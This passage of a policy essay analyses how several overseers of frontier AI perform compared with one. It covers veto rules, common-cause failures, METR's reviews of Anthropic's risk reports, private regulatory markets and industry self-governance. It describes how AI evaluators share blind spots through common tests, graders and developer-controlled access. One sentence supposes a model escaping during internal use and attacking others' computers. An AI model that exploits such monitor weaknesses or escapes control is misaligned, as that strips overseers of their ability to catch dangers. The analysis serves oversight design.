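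Jonathan Bendor applied the argument to city transport agencies, which usually have a monopoly. *Redundancy in Public Transit* (Bendor, 1980) examined planning and operations to test whether redundancy makes existing services more reliable and helps with designing new ones. In *Parallel Systems*, a later book quoted by the website Farnam Street, Bendor explained the arithmetic with a car that has two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail one time in a hundred.

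When an earthquake closed the Bay Bridge in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1989, drivers could take other bridges, and many commuters switched to the rail tube under the bay, which had plenty of unused capacity, according to Access Magazine. Everyone knew that the bridge was closed, but an overseer that misses a danger doesn't know it has failed, so nobody calls for the backup. Overlapping overseers of AI therefore can't be kept in reserve. Each has to check every model, which costs more.

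### Who can stop a release

Suppose that three overseers check each new model, and that each misses a danger 20 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop the release and they err independently, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. A single overseer would have to miss dangers 25 times less often to do as well.

This result depends on each overseer having a veto. If the developer needs only one approval and may ask all three, a dangerous model passes unless all three catch it, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Adding overseers then makes the public less safe, because each one gives the developer another chance at a mistaken approval.

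Vetoes also block some safe models, because overseers raise false alarms. If three overseers with vetoes each wrongly object to 10 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will block 1 − 0.9³ of them, or about 27 percent.

NASA has faced the same tradeoff. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to explain why NASA launched the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. Requiring every unit to approve a launch makes unsafe launches rarer but needless delays more common. Letting any one unit approve it has the opposite effect. Extra units therefore make an agency better at avoiding one of these errors, not more reliable in general.

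The Challenger case also shows why the power to stop matters. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued that it was too cold to fly, but they had no veto. Their managers overruled them, and the officials with the final say never heard about the objection.

A rule between the two extremes can do better than a single overseer on both counts:

| Rule | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models blocked |
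|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of three must object to block | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 49% | 0.1% |

The best choice depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that 10 releases in 1,000 are dangerous. Going from one overseer to three who can each veto a release would stop about two more dangerous releases and block about 169 more safe ones, or about 88 for each extra danger caught. This is worthwhile if a false alarm delays a release by a few weeks while somebody examines the objection, and a missed danger could start an epidemic. It would clearly not be worthwhile for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad cooking advice. Vetoes are therefore most valuable against irreversible harms, which are also the harms least suited to experiments with rival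 rules.

### Twenty-seven programs and one missile

All these figures are based on the assumption that the overseers err independently. Software engineers once made a similar assumption. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams each write a version of a program, running every version, and accepting the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control part of its wings.

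Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students could consult textbooks, but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million.

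Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means the points are on a line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults occurred across both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem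 may be harder for everybody.

The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. In the original paper, they concluded that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the formula for independent failures predicts, but they were careful not to call separate versions useless.

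In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Suppose 30 percent of each overseer's misses have a common cause, such as a test all three use that overlooks a certain kind of danger. All three would then miss 6 percent of dangers for that reason (30 percent of the 20 percent each one misses). Separate errors that happen to coincide add about 0.3 percentage points. In total, all three would miss about 6.3 percent of dangers, almost eight times the earlier figure.

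If 30 percent of each overseer's misses have a common cause, even a hundred overseers would all miss at least 6 percent of dangers. If the same three overseers cut that share to 15 percent, they would all miss only about 3.5 percent. In this example, making the existing overseers less alike prevents more misses than adding any number of new ones.

Overseers can miss the same dangers even if they use different tests. Suppose that 80 percent of dangers are easy to find and 20 percent are hard, and that each overseer misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones. Each overseer still misses 20 percent overall. But about half of the hard dangers get past all three overseers, so about 10 percent of all dangers go undetected, even if the overseers never communicate.

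When the failures that matter are rare, it is hard to tell in advance how much overseers' failures will overlap. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't establish that separate versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for assuming so are too weak. Testing AI overseers is a little easier, because they make ordinary mistakes as well as catastrophic ones. A government could give three overseers the same models with 100 planted flaws and record which flaws all three miss. If each misses 20 and their failures are independent, about one flaw should escape all three, so six or more would suggest they share a blind spot.

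### More guards and less security

After September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards could make the sites less secure, because guards respond to each other and added components can bring new ways to fail.

One danger of adding guards is that an extra guard may be working for the terrorists. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine keeps the plane in the air if the other stops, but every added engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Adding AI overseers carries a comparable risk, because each one that receives an unreleased model is another place from which somebody could steal it. The intrusions of 2026 began during safety tests.

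Guards may also shirk, because each expects the others to do the work. More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected shirking. Another possible explanation is that the reviewers all trusted the same documents, which would make the crash a common-cause failure. Norman's example of such a failure is the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive the loss of two. In 1989, one DC-10's tail engine exploded, and fragments cut all three systems.

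Finally, people who feel protected may take more risks. Norman compares this to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts. An AI developer that expects three outside teams to check a model might spend less time checking it first.

In the running example, shirking would have to be severe to make three overseers worse than one. If each relaxed until it missed 35 percent of dangers, the three together would miss only 4.3 percent, provided they erred independently. If 30 percent of each overseer's misses had a cause common to all three, the figure would be about 12 percent, still below the 20 percent that a single diligent overseer misses. Overconfidence among developers could do more harm. With the same share of common-cause misses, three diligent overseers let through a little less than a third as many dangerous models as one. A developer that became slightly more than three times as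 likely to submit a dangerous model would therefore cancel the benefit.

Nobody knows how strong these effects are. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes a model Sagan used to illustrate shirking, in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are the best force, at 84 percent, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each additional guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The best force then has five guards and is about 92 percent effective. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness rises to almost 100 percent and stays there as more guards are added.

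Sagan's argument therefore gives reasons for caution but doesn't establish that extra guards backfire. Ghaffarzadegan simulated the argument and found that shared failures could make a larger guard force counterproductive, but overconfidence alone could not. The simulation rested mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true but isn't separate evidence for them.

Bunn also thought that adding guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. A lone AI evaluator is in a somewhat similar position, because it may hesitate to criticize the company that gives it access. The company would find it awkward to punish several evaluators who agreed with each other.

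On the other hand, Bunn noted that plants hiring in a hurry might lower their standards and cut training. Expertise in testing frontier models is scarce too, and this is the best reply supporters of a central body have to the redundancy argument. If a single agency employed all the experts whom the three overseers would have divided among themselves, and so missed only 5 percent of dangers, it would do better than the three overseers, who miss 6.3 percent with their shared blind spot. If it also raised false alarms at the usual 10 percent rate, it would block far fewer safe models than they would.

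### What AI's overseers have in common

Shared tests are the most obvious common cause of missed dangers. The joint tests run by the international network of AI institutes make its members' results easier to compare, but they also make the members more likely to miss the same things. Comparable results and varied methods both matter, so overseers could agree on a common core of tests and each spend part of their time on methods that the others don't use. Overseers also share suppliers. In the 2026 incidents, several developers' failures involved one testing vendor.

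Access is a deeper problem because the developer usually grants it. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute before launch, and Anthropic gave no reason. If a developer can leave out one of the three overseers in the example, the remaining two both miss about 8 percent of dangers, compared with the 6.3 percent that all three miss. The developer could do more damage by leaving out the overseer most likely to object.

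A developer also decides what its evaluators see. If it gives three teams the same incomplete records, or a version of the model that differs from the one it will sell, all three can judge carefully and still be wrong.

Staff move between the few organizations that need them. In 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to keep chairing a public research funding agency. Liam Byrne, who chairs another parliamentary committee, noted Clifford's resignation from the agency in a letter to the government and asked whether it would review its rules on such moves. Clifford was a public official rather than an evaluator, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a similar conflict of interest.

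Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That rule limits the developer's influence over evaluators but doesn't make them independent of each other. Two nonprofits could refuse a developer's money and still rely on the same few donors, hire people with the same training, and worry about the same risks.

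AI models could become another shared source of error. Evaluators increasingly have too much text to read, so they may be tempted to let a model grade test results or search records. If three evaluators use the same model as a grader, a mistake it makes consistently will appear in all three reports. The risk is greatest when the grader comes from the developer under review, because closely related models may have the same blind spots. In their joint tests, the institutes found that automated grading still needed human checks.

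Separate governments protect against one kind of common-cause failure that separate teams inside an agency can't. A president who wanted a favored company to release its model could put pressure on every federal tester at once, but could not give orders to the European Commission. Having more authorities doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared mistakes, however, because three governments that use the same vendor, tests and grader have less technical redundancy than one agency with three teams that work differently.

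### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly given a second opinion on Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on the risks of automating AI research in a February report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Much of the other evidence was not public, and METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

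The next disagreement was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

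The public sentence may well have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it concealed how close the figure was to 2 and how unsure Anthropic was about it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

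METR also made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed its employees about 15 times, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

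The main measurement behind this, from Anthropic's version of a public index of model capabilities, was 1.9. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's estimate is therefore a careful judgment about uncertain data and doesn't prove that Anthropic's was wrong.

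This is good evidence that a second reader can catch something the public could not. METR found the problem by comparing the private report with the public one, which an evaluator limited to published documents could not have done. METR also criticized the company twice within a year, which makes it less likely that it was keeping quiet to preserve its access.

The case is weaker evidence for redundancy of the three-overseer kind. METR worked largely from Anthropic's own data, so an error in the data could have misled both organizations. Their agreement that catastrophic risk was low therefore counts for less than if each had measured the risk separately. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's team worked in Anthropic's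 offices with Anthropic's equipment. METR also had no veto, and its review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This worry is reasonable, because publishing the details might worsen the race that makes acceleration dangerous. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

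Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. A second evaluator with the same unredacted access could check METR's judgment without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors. This evaluator would be most useful if it collected some of its own data, used different methods, and answered to someone other than the developer. A government body bound to secrecy could do this, and the EU's AI Office already has the legal powers it would need. The Office could also order a correction, which METR can't.

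## Forum shopping, leakage and licensed private regulators

Extra overseers protect the public only if developers have to answer to them. A developer that can choose may pick a lenient authority (forum shopping) or move its work to a place with weaker rules (leakage). Authorities that want to keep companies then have a reason to relax their own rules. But competition between authorities has sometimes made rules stricter, and researchers understand fairly well when to expect each result.

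### Delaware and California

An American company can get its charter from any state and then do business in all of them. States competed for chartering revenue by relaxing their requirements, and Delaware won with the rules that most favored managers. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) traces the idea of a race to the bottom to studies of this kind of competition. In such a race, governments keep weakening their rules because each fears losing business to the others.

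Vogel and Kagan cite Spar and Yoffie's analysis of when to expect a race to the bottom. Companies must make much the same product everywhere, rules must differ greatly between countries, and leaving must be cheap, both in abandoned investments and in moving expenses. Corporate charters fit these conditions well because a company can change its legal home without moving its operations, but factories usually don't fit them. The studies that Vogel and Kagan review found no evidence that states or countries with strict environmental rules had more trouble attracting investment, and complying with the rules cost most firms relatively little.

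Vogel had earlier described the opposite pattern, which he called the California effect. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standards. Once it has paid for the change, it may want its own government to adopt the same standards, because one version of a product is cheaper to make than two and the rule burdens competitors that haven't adapted. Canada, for example, tightened its car emission standards in response to changes in California and the United States as a whole. The Brussels effect works much the same way.

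Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the California effect more likely:

- **The rule concerns the product itself.** Steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one, so buyers have no reason to insist on the clean furnace.
- **The strict market is large** compared with the laxer one.
- **Changing costs less** than losing access to that market.
- **The exporter's main market is much stricter** than its home country.

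Research on labor rights supports the last point. Greenhill found that a country's labor rights depended more on those of its trading partners than on how open it was to trade.

Two European trade disputes show how much the cost of compliance affects whether other countries adopt a market's rules. When the European Community restricted fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, its trading partners strengthened their own rules, Canada more than the United States. The restriction targeted trapping methods rather than the fur itself, but Europe had tied it to market access, and compliance was fairly cheap. When Europe banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, compliance would have been much more expensive for American producers. The United States kept its rules and gave up an important export market.

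### Where a developer could go

An AI developer could move its legal headquarters more cheaply than any other part of its business, as a company can when it wants a Delaware charter. A law that covered only companies headquartered in one state would therefore be easy to escape. California has more power over developers as long as their staff and many of their customers are there.

Training sites are harder to move because data centers take years to build and can't be relocated. But developers keep planning new ones and can rent computing power abroad, so a strict rule on training could still change where the next model is trained. The EU largely avoids this problem by attaching duties to models that reach its market, wherever they were trained. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the AI Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly.

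A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can block users in a country, but it then loses the sales there. Suppose a developer has $2 billion a year in EU sales, and complying with EU rules costs $50 million. Giving up those sales to save $50 million would be foolish, especially as the safety tests it pays for are useful everywhere.

Delays are different because a developer can confine them to one market. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $4 billion a year, again with a fifth from the EU. Delaying its release everywhere by three months would cost $1 billion, while delaying it only in the EU would cost $200 million. The developer would probably release the model elsewhere first. The EU can therefore use its market to improve a developer's testing worldwide, but it has little power to postpone a release in other countries.

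Open-weight release weakens even the first kind of influence. A company that gives its model away loses no fees when a government bans the model, though it may still want to sell other products in that market. The EU therefore has some influence over Meta, but little over a small laboratory with no European business. Anyone can also copy the weights across borders.

Money laundering, which Vogel and Kagan discuss using work by Beth Simmons, is a better comparison for a foreign laboratory that publishes a dangerous model. A country with lax banking rules may profit from dirty money while the main financial centers suffer the consequences, so market forces alone won't make it stricter. The financial centers put pressure on such countries through international institutions. Governments that wanted to stop the laboratory would probably need to apply similar pressure.

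### How much has leaked

There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or training to escape a safety law. The clearer cases involve companies withholding products from a market. In June 2026, Apple said it had no timeline for bringing its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In July, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reported research linking slower releases of language models to privacy law.

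Neither case involves an AI safety rule, and the first rests on the account of a company that wanted the rules relaxed. Both cases also show companies withholding products, which isn't the same as leakage. If Apple sells a feature in Texas but not in France, French customers go without it, but no dangerous activity has moved. Anthropic's decision not to submit a model to the UK's AI Security Institute looks a little more like forum shopping, but the company gave no reason and didn't need the institute's approval.

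The fact that developers have not relocated is only weak evidence that strict rules would not cause leakage. The state laws and the EU's enforcement powers are new, and most of the duties involve paperwork and tests that a large developer can easily afford. A rule that could delay a model's release by a year would give developers a much stronger reason to leave.

Ostrom described a second kind of leakage, which works through prices and doesn't require anyone to move. If a government restricts logging in one forest, timber becomes more expensive, and landowners elsewhere have more reason to cut down their trees. Similarly, if a rule made the most carefully tested models scarce or expensive, customers might switch to a developer that tests less, which would then have more money to build its next model.

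Governments may also regulate less because they fear leakage, whether or not it would happen. Vogel and Kagan note that studies showing cleaner air don't rule this out, since governments might have gone further without the fear of losing business. In AI, there is more evidence for this effect than for relocation, since worries about competitiveness helped delay President Trump's order on vetting models and the implementation of the AI Act. A supporter of central oversight could fairly argue that a national rule would remove states' fear of losing business to each other, but it would not remove the fear of losing to China.

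### A market in regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes letting developers choose among competing licensed private regulators, under conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

They start from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn broad goals into detailed rules for AI. Companies and industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but voters can't hold them accountable for choices about whose safety matters and how much risk is acceptable. The proposal divides the work:

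1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, or principles, such as fair treatment in hiring.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, develop methods for achieving those outcomes. They apply for a license and have to show that their methods work.
3. The government requires each developer to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The developer can choose among them and switch later.
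4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. It can impose fines if the government has authorized it to.
5. The government audits the results, and restricts, suspends or revokes the license of a regulator that falls short.

One of their examples is the risk that someone could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which tries to get a model to do harmful things. A group of experts would license the companies whose work "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to such misuse. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and raise their standards as testing methods improved.

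Licensing private regulators is attractive because people could make money by inventing better ways to oversee AI. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the same incentives or the freedom to take risks. A private regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments through one regulator even if those governments never agreed on common rules.

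The market for licensed private regulators is designed to let companies switch regulators easily, which is one of the conditions for a race to the bottom. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not on safety, because every licensed regulator would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government. This works if the government can tell which regulators are achieving those outcomes and is willing to revoke licenses. If it can't tell, regulators can compete on cost by being lenient.

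Frontier AI is also an awkward place to start licensing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark see an advantage in having a government supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so the government might have as many regulators to supervise as developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators may fail if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI, since each regulator must have several clients and face a real risk of losing them. A worldwide market would help, but probably not enough for models that so few companies can build.

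### Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds on an earlier version of that proposal but makes participation voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, which would certify developers and audit them once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by others misusing its model. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

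Ball worries less about capture by AI companies than about capture by doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all have something to lose from AI. A single regulator would give each of them one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs. Ball would therefore give the commission narrow powers to license and investigate, but no broad authority to write rules.

The proposal has an unusual defense against forum shopping. If the commission revokes a private body's license for negligence, every developer the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits. Suppose two developers choose the most lenient body, and one then releases a model that causes a disaster. The other could lose its protection too, so both have a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency.

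This also makes liability something close to a penalty default, because developers dislike it and know how to avoid it. But the threat of revoking a certifier's license becomes less credible as more developers share that certifier. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its license would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might overlook a failure instead.

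The protection also removes one reason for certified developers to prevent misuse. Ball suggests possible limits, such as ending the protection when deaths or property damage pass a certain level, which would restore the threat of lawsuits for the largest harms. A company would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during internal use and attacked someone else's computers. The protection would therefore not cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

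California legislators considered a similar exchange in 2025. An early version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defense in some injury lawsuits.

### What a government can measure

Regulatory markets work best where harm is common enough to count. Suppose two private regulators each oversee driverless taxis that travel 500 million miles a year. If the taxis have 1 injury crash per million miles under one regulator and 1.2 under the other, the government would expect to count 500 crashes under the first and 600 under the second. Chance would typically move the gap between the counts by about 33, so a gap of 100 would be quite good evidence of a real difference after a single year. The government could warn the worse regulator and revoke its license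 if it didn't improve.

Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare for the government to judge licensed private regulators by their results, so the experts in the biological weapons example would be judging the regulators' methods. That may be the best anyone can do, but it requires the government to have much of the expertise it was supposed to buy from the market.

A government can use test scores instead, as China does. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. Officials can easily check these numbers, but a developer can train a model to pass a known kind of test, and a good score doesn't show how the model would respond to a determined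 criminal with a new approach.

Hadfield and Clark give two cautionary examples of governments delegating oversight and then failing to supervise it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies faced no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for errors in their ratings. Before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise this properly. A market in AI regulators would have the same weakness if legislators underfunded the office that licensed them.

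### What paid auditors report

Paid certifiers can fail through incompetence as well as dishonesty. Ostrom, drawing on a review by Sovacool and Brown, cites a study of 93 randomly chosen projects that sought carbon credits. In most cases, the consultants who had to validate the emission cuts lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, didn't follow instructions and spent only a few hours on each case. These findings don't show how many of the projects failed to cut emissions, but they suggest that a government shouldn't assume a certificate reflects careful work.

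The best evidence on dishonesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Formal safeguards included a cap on how many factories a team could audit, a three-year limit on working for the same factory, and loss of certification for inaccurate reports. But factories could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost.

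Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
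3. Independent technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to file such a false report. Under the old system, auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system reduced that by 50 to 70 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

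Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an honest report put those factories at the greatest risk.

The four changes together removed most of the bias, but the researchers tested them as a package, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Copying only the central payment, for instance, might not produce the same result. Non-randomized evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

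Neither proposal for private AI regulators includes the whole package:

| | Gujarat trial | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Random assignment | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer | Not specified |
| Who checks the examiner | Independent agencies, by repeating a fifth of the readings | The government, by auditing results | The government, when it investigates or renews a license |
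| Penalty for poor work | Lower pay | Loss of license | Loss of license, and of legal protection for all clients |

Repeat checks would be affordable for frontier AI. If developers submitted 40 models and major updates a year, rechecking a fifth of them would mean eight extra evaluations. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but one may find a dangerous ability in a model that the other misses because it tried harder or had a better idea. Whoever pays the evaluators would have to be careful not to treat every missed flaw as dishonesty.

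Random assignment is harder to reconcile with a market because regulators compete for developers' business. They could compete for assignments instead. An agency could start by giving each licensed regulator an equal share of the developers, then give more work to those whose findings held up best when another team repeated the tests. Regulators would still profit from inventing better methods, but would not gain by pleasing a developer. The agency would have to set the fees itself, and rotate assignments so that no regulator depended on a single company.

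Illinois could try much of this before its audits begin in 2028. Under its law, developers hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. The state could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer at random, and pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to.

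## Whether a handful of developers can govern themselves

Without waiting for a law, frontier developers could set up such a fund, inspect each other's work and agree on when to slow down. Some of their leaders want something like this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. President Trump told reporters "They're going to be policing each other" when six companies signed the White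 House accord later that month (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

### Why small numbers might help

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the classic reason for optimism about small groups. Suppose a safety tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $40 million to an industry. If 50 equal companies share the benefit, each gains $800,000, and none of them will build the tool alone. If there are five companies and one has 30 percent of the market, that company gains $12 million, so it will pay for the tool even if the other four contribute nothing. Members of a small group can also see more easily who isn't contributing. But Olson expected even small groups to supply too little of a shared good, because whoever pays for it ignores most of the benefit to the others.

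Elinor Ostrom found that groups could often do more than this. In one set of 47 irrigation systems she describes, farmers ran 25, and 18 of those performed well, a higher share than among the government-run systems. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. The fishers had made these rules themselves and often enforced them.

Frontier developers look like good candidates for the same treatment because they are few, many of their senior people have worked together, and they deal with each other again with every new generation of models.

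### The design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that successful groups had in common, but the case studies contained too many different ones, with 27 about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. So in 1990 she proposed eight broader design principles that long-lasting systems tended to share and failed ones lacked.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that bore on the principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73, and most of the criticism came from theoretical papers rather than fieldwork. The review also coded 77 individual cases, after splitting three of the principles into two parts each. A case counted as support for a principle if the group followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow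 it and failed.

| Principle | Cases for and against | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 53 to 10 | Partly met: training costs keep most companies out, but developers can't exclude a newcomer |
| 1b. Clear limits on the resource | 29 to 13 | Missing: a model can do harm almost anywhere |
| 2a. Rules that fit local conditions | 25 to 5 | Met: each developer writes its own safety framework |
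| 2b. Costs in proportion to benefits | 20 to 2 | Missing: a careful developer pays, and everyone gains |
| 3. Most people affected can help change the rules | 36 to 13 | Partly met: developers can, but most of the public can't |
| 4a. Monitors check users and the resource | 50 to 13 | Partly met: outside evaluators check some developers |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 to 3 | Missing: an evaluator depends on the company it checks, not on the group |
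| 5. Penalties that rise with the offense | 25 to 11 | Missing: developers can't fine each other |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 to 10 | Missing: no forum decides whether a competitor's model is too dangerous |
| 7. Government respects the group's right to make rules | 35 to 16 | Partly met: the White House encourages self-policing, but antitrust law may forbid some agreements |
| 8. Several linked layers of governance | 34 to 17 | Partly met: the layers exist, but the links are weak |

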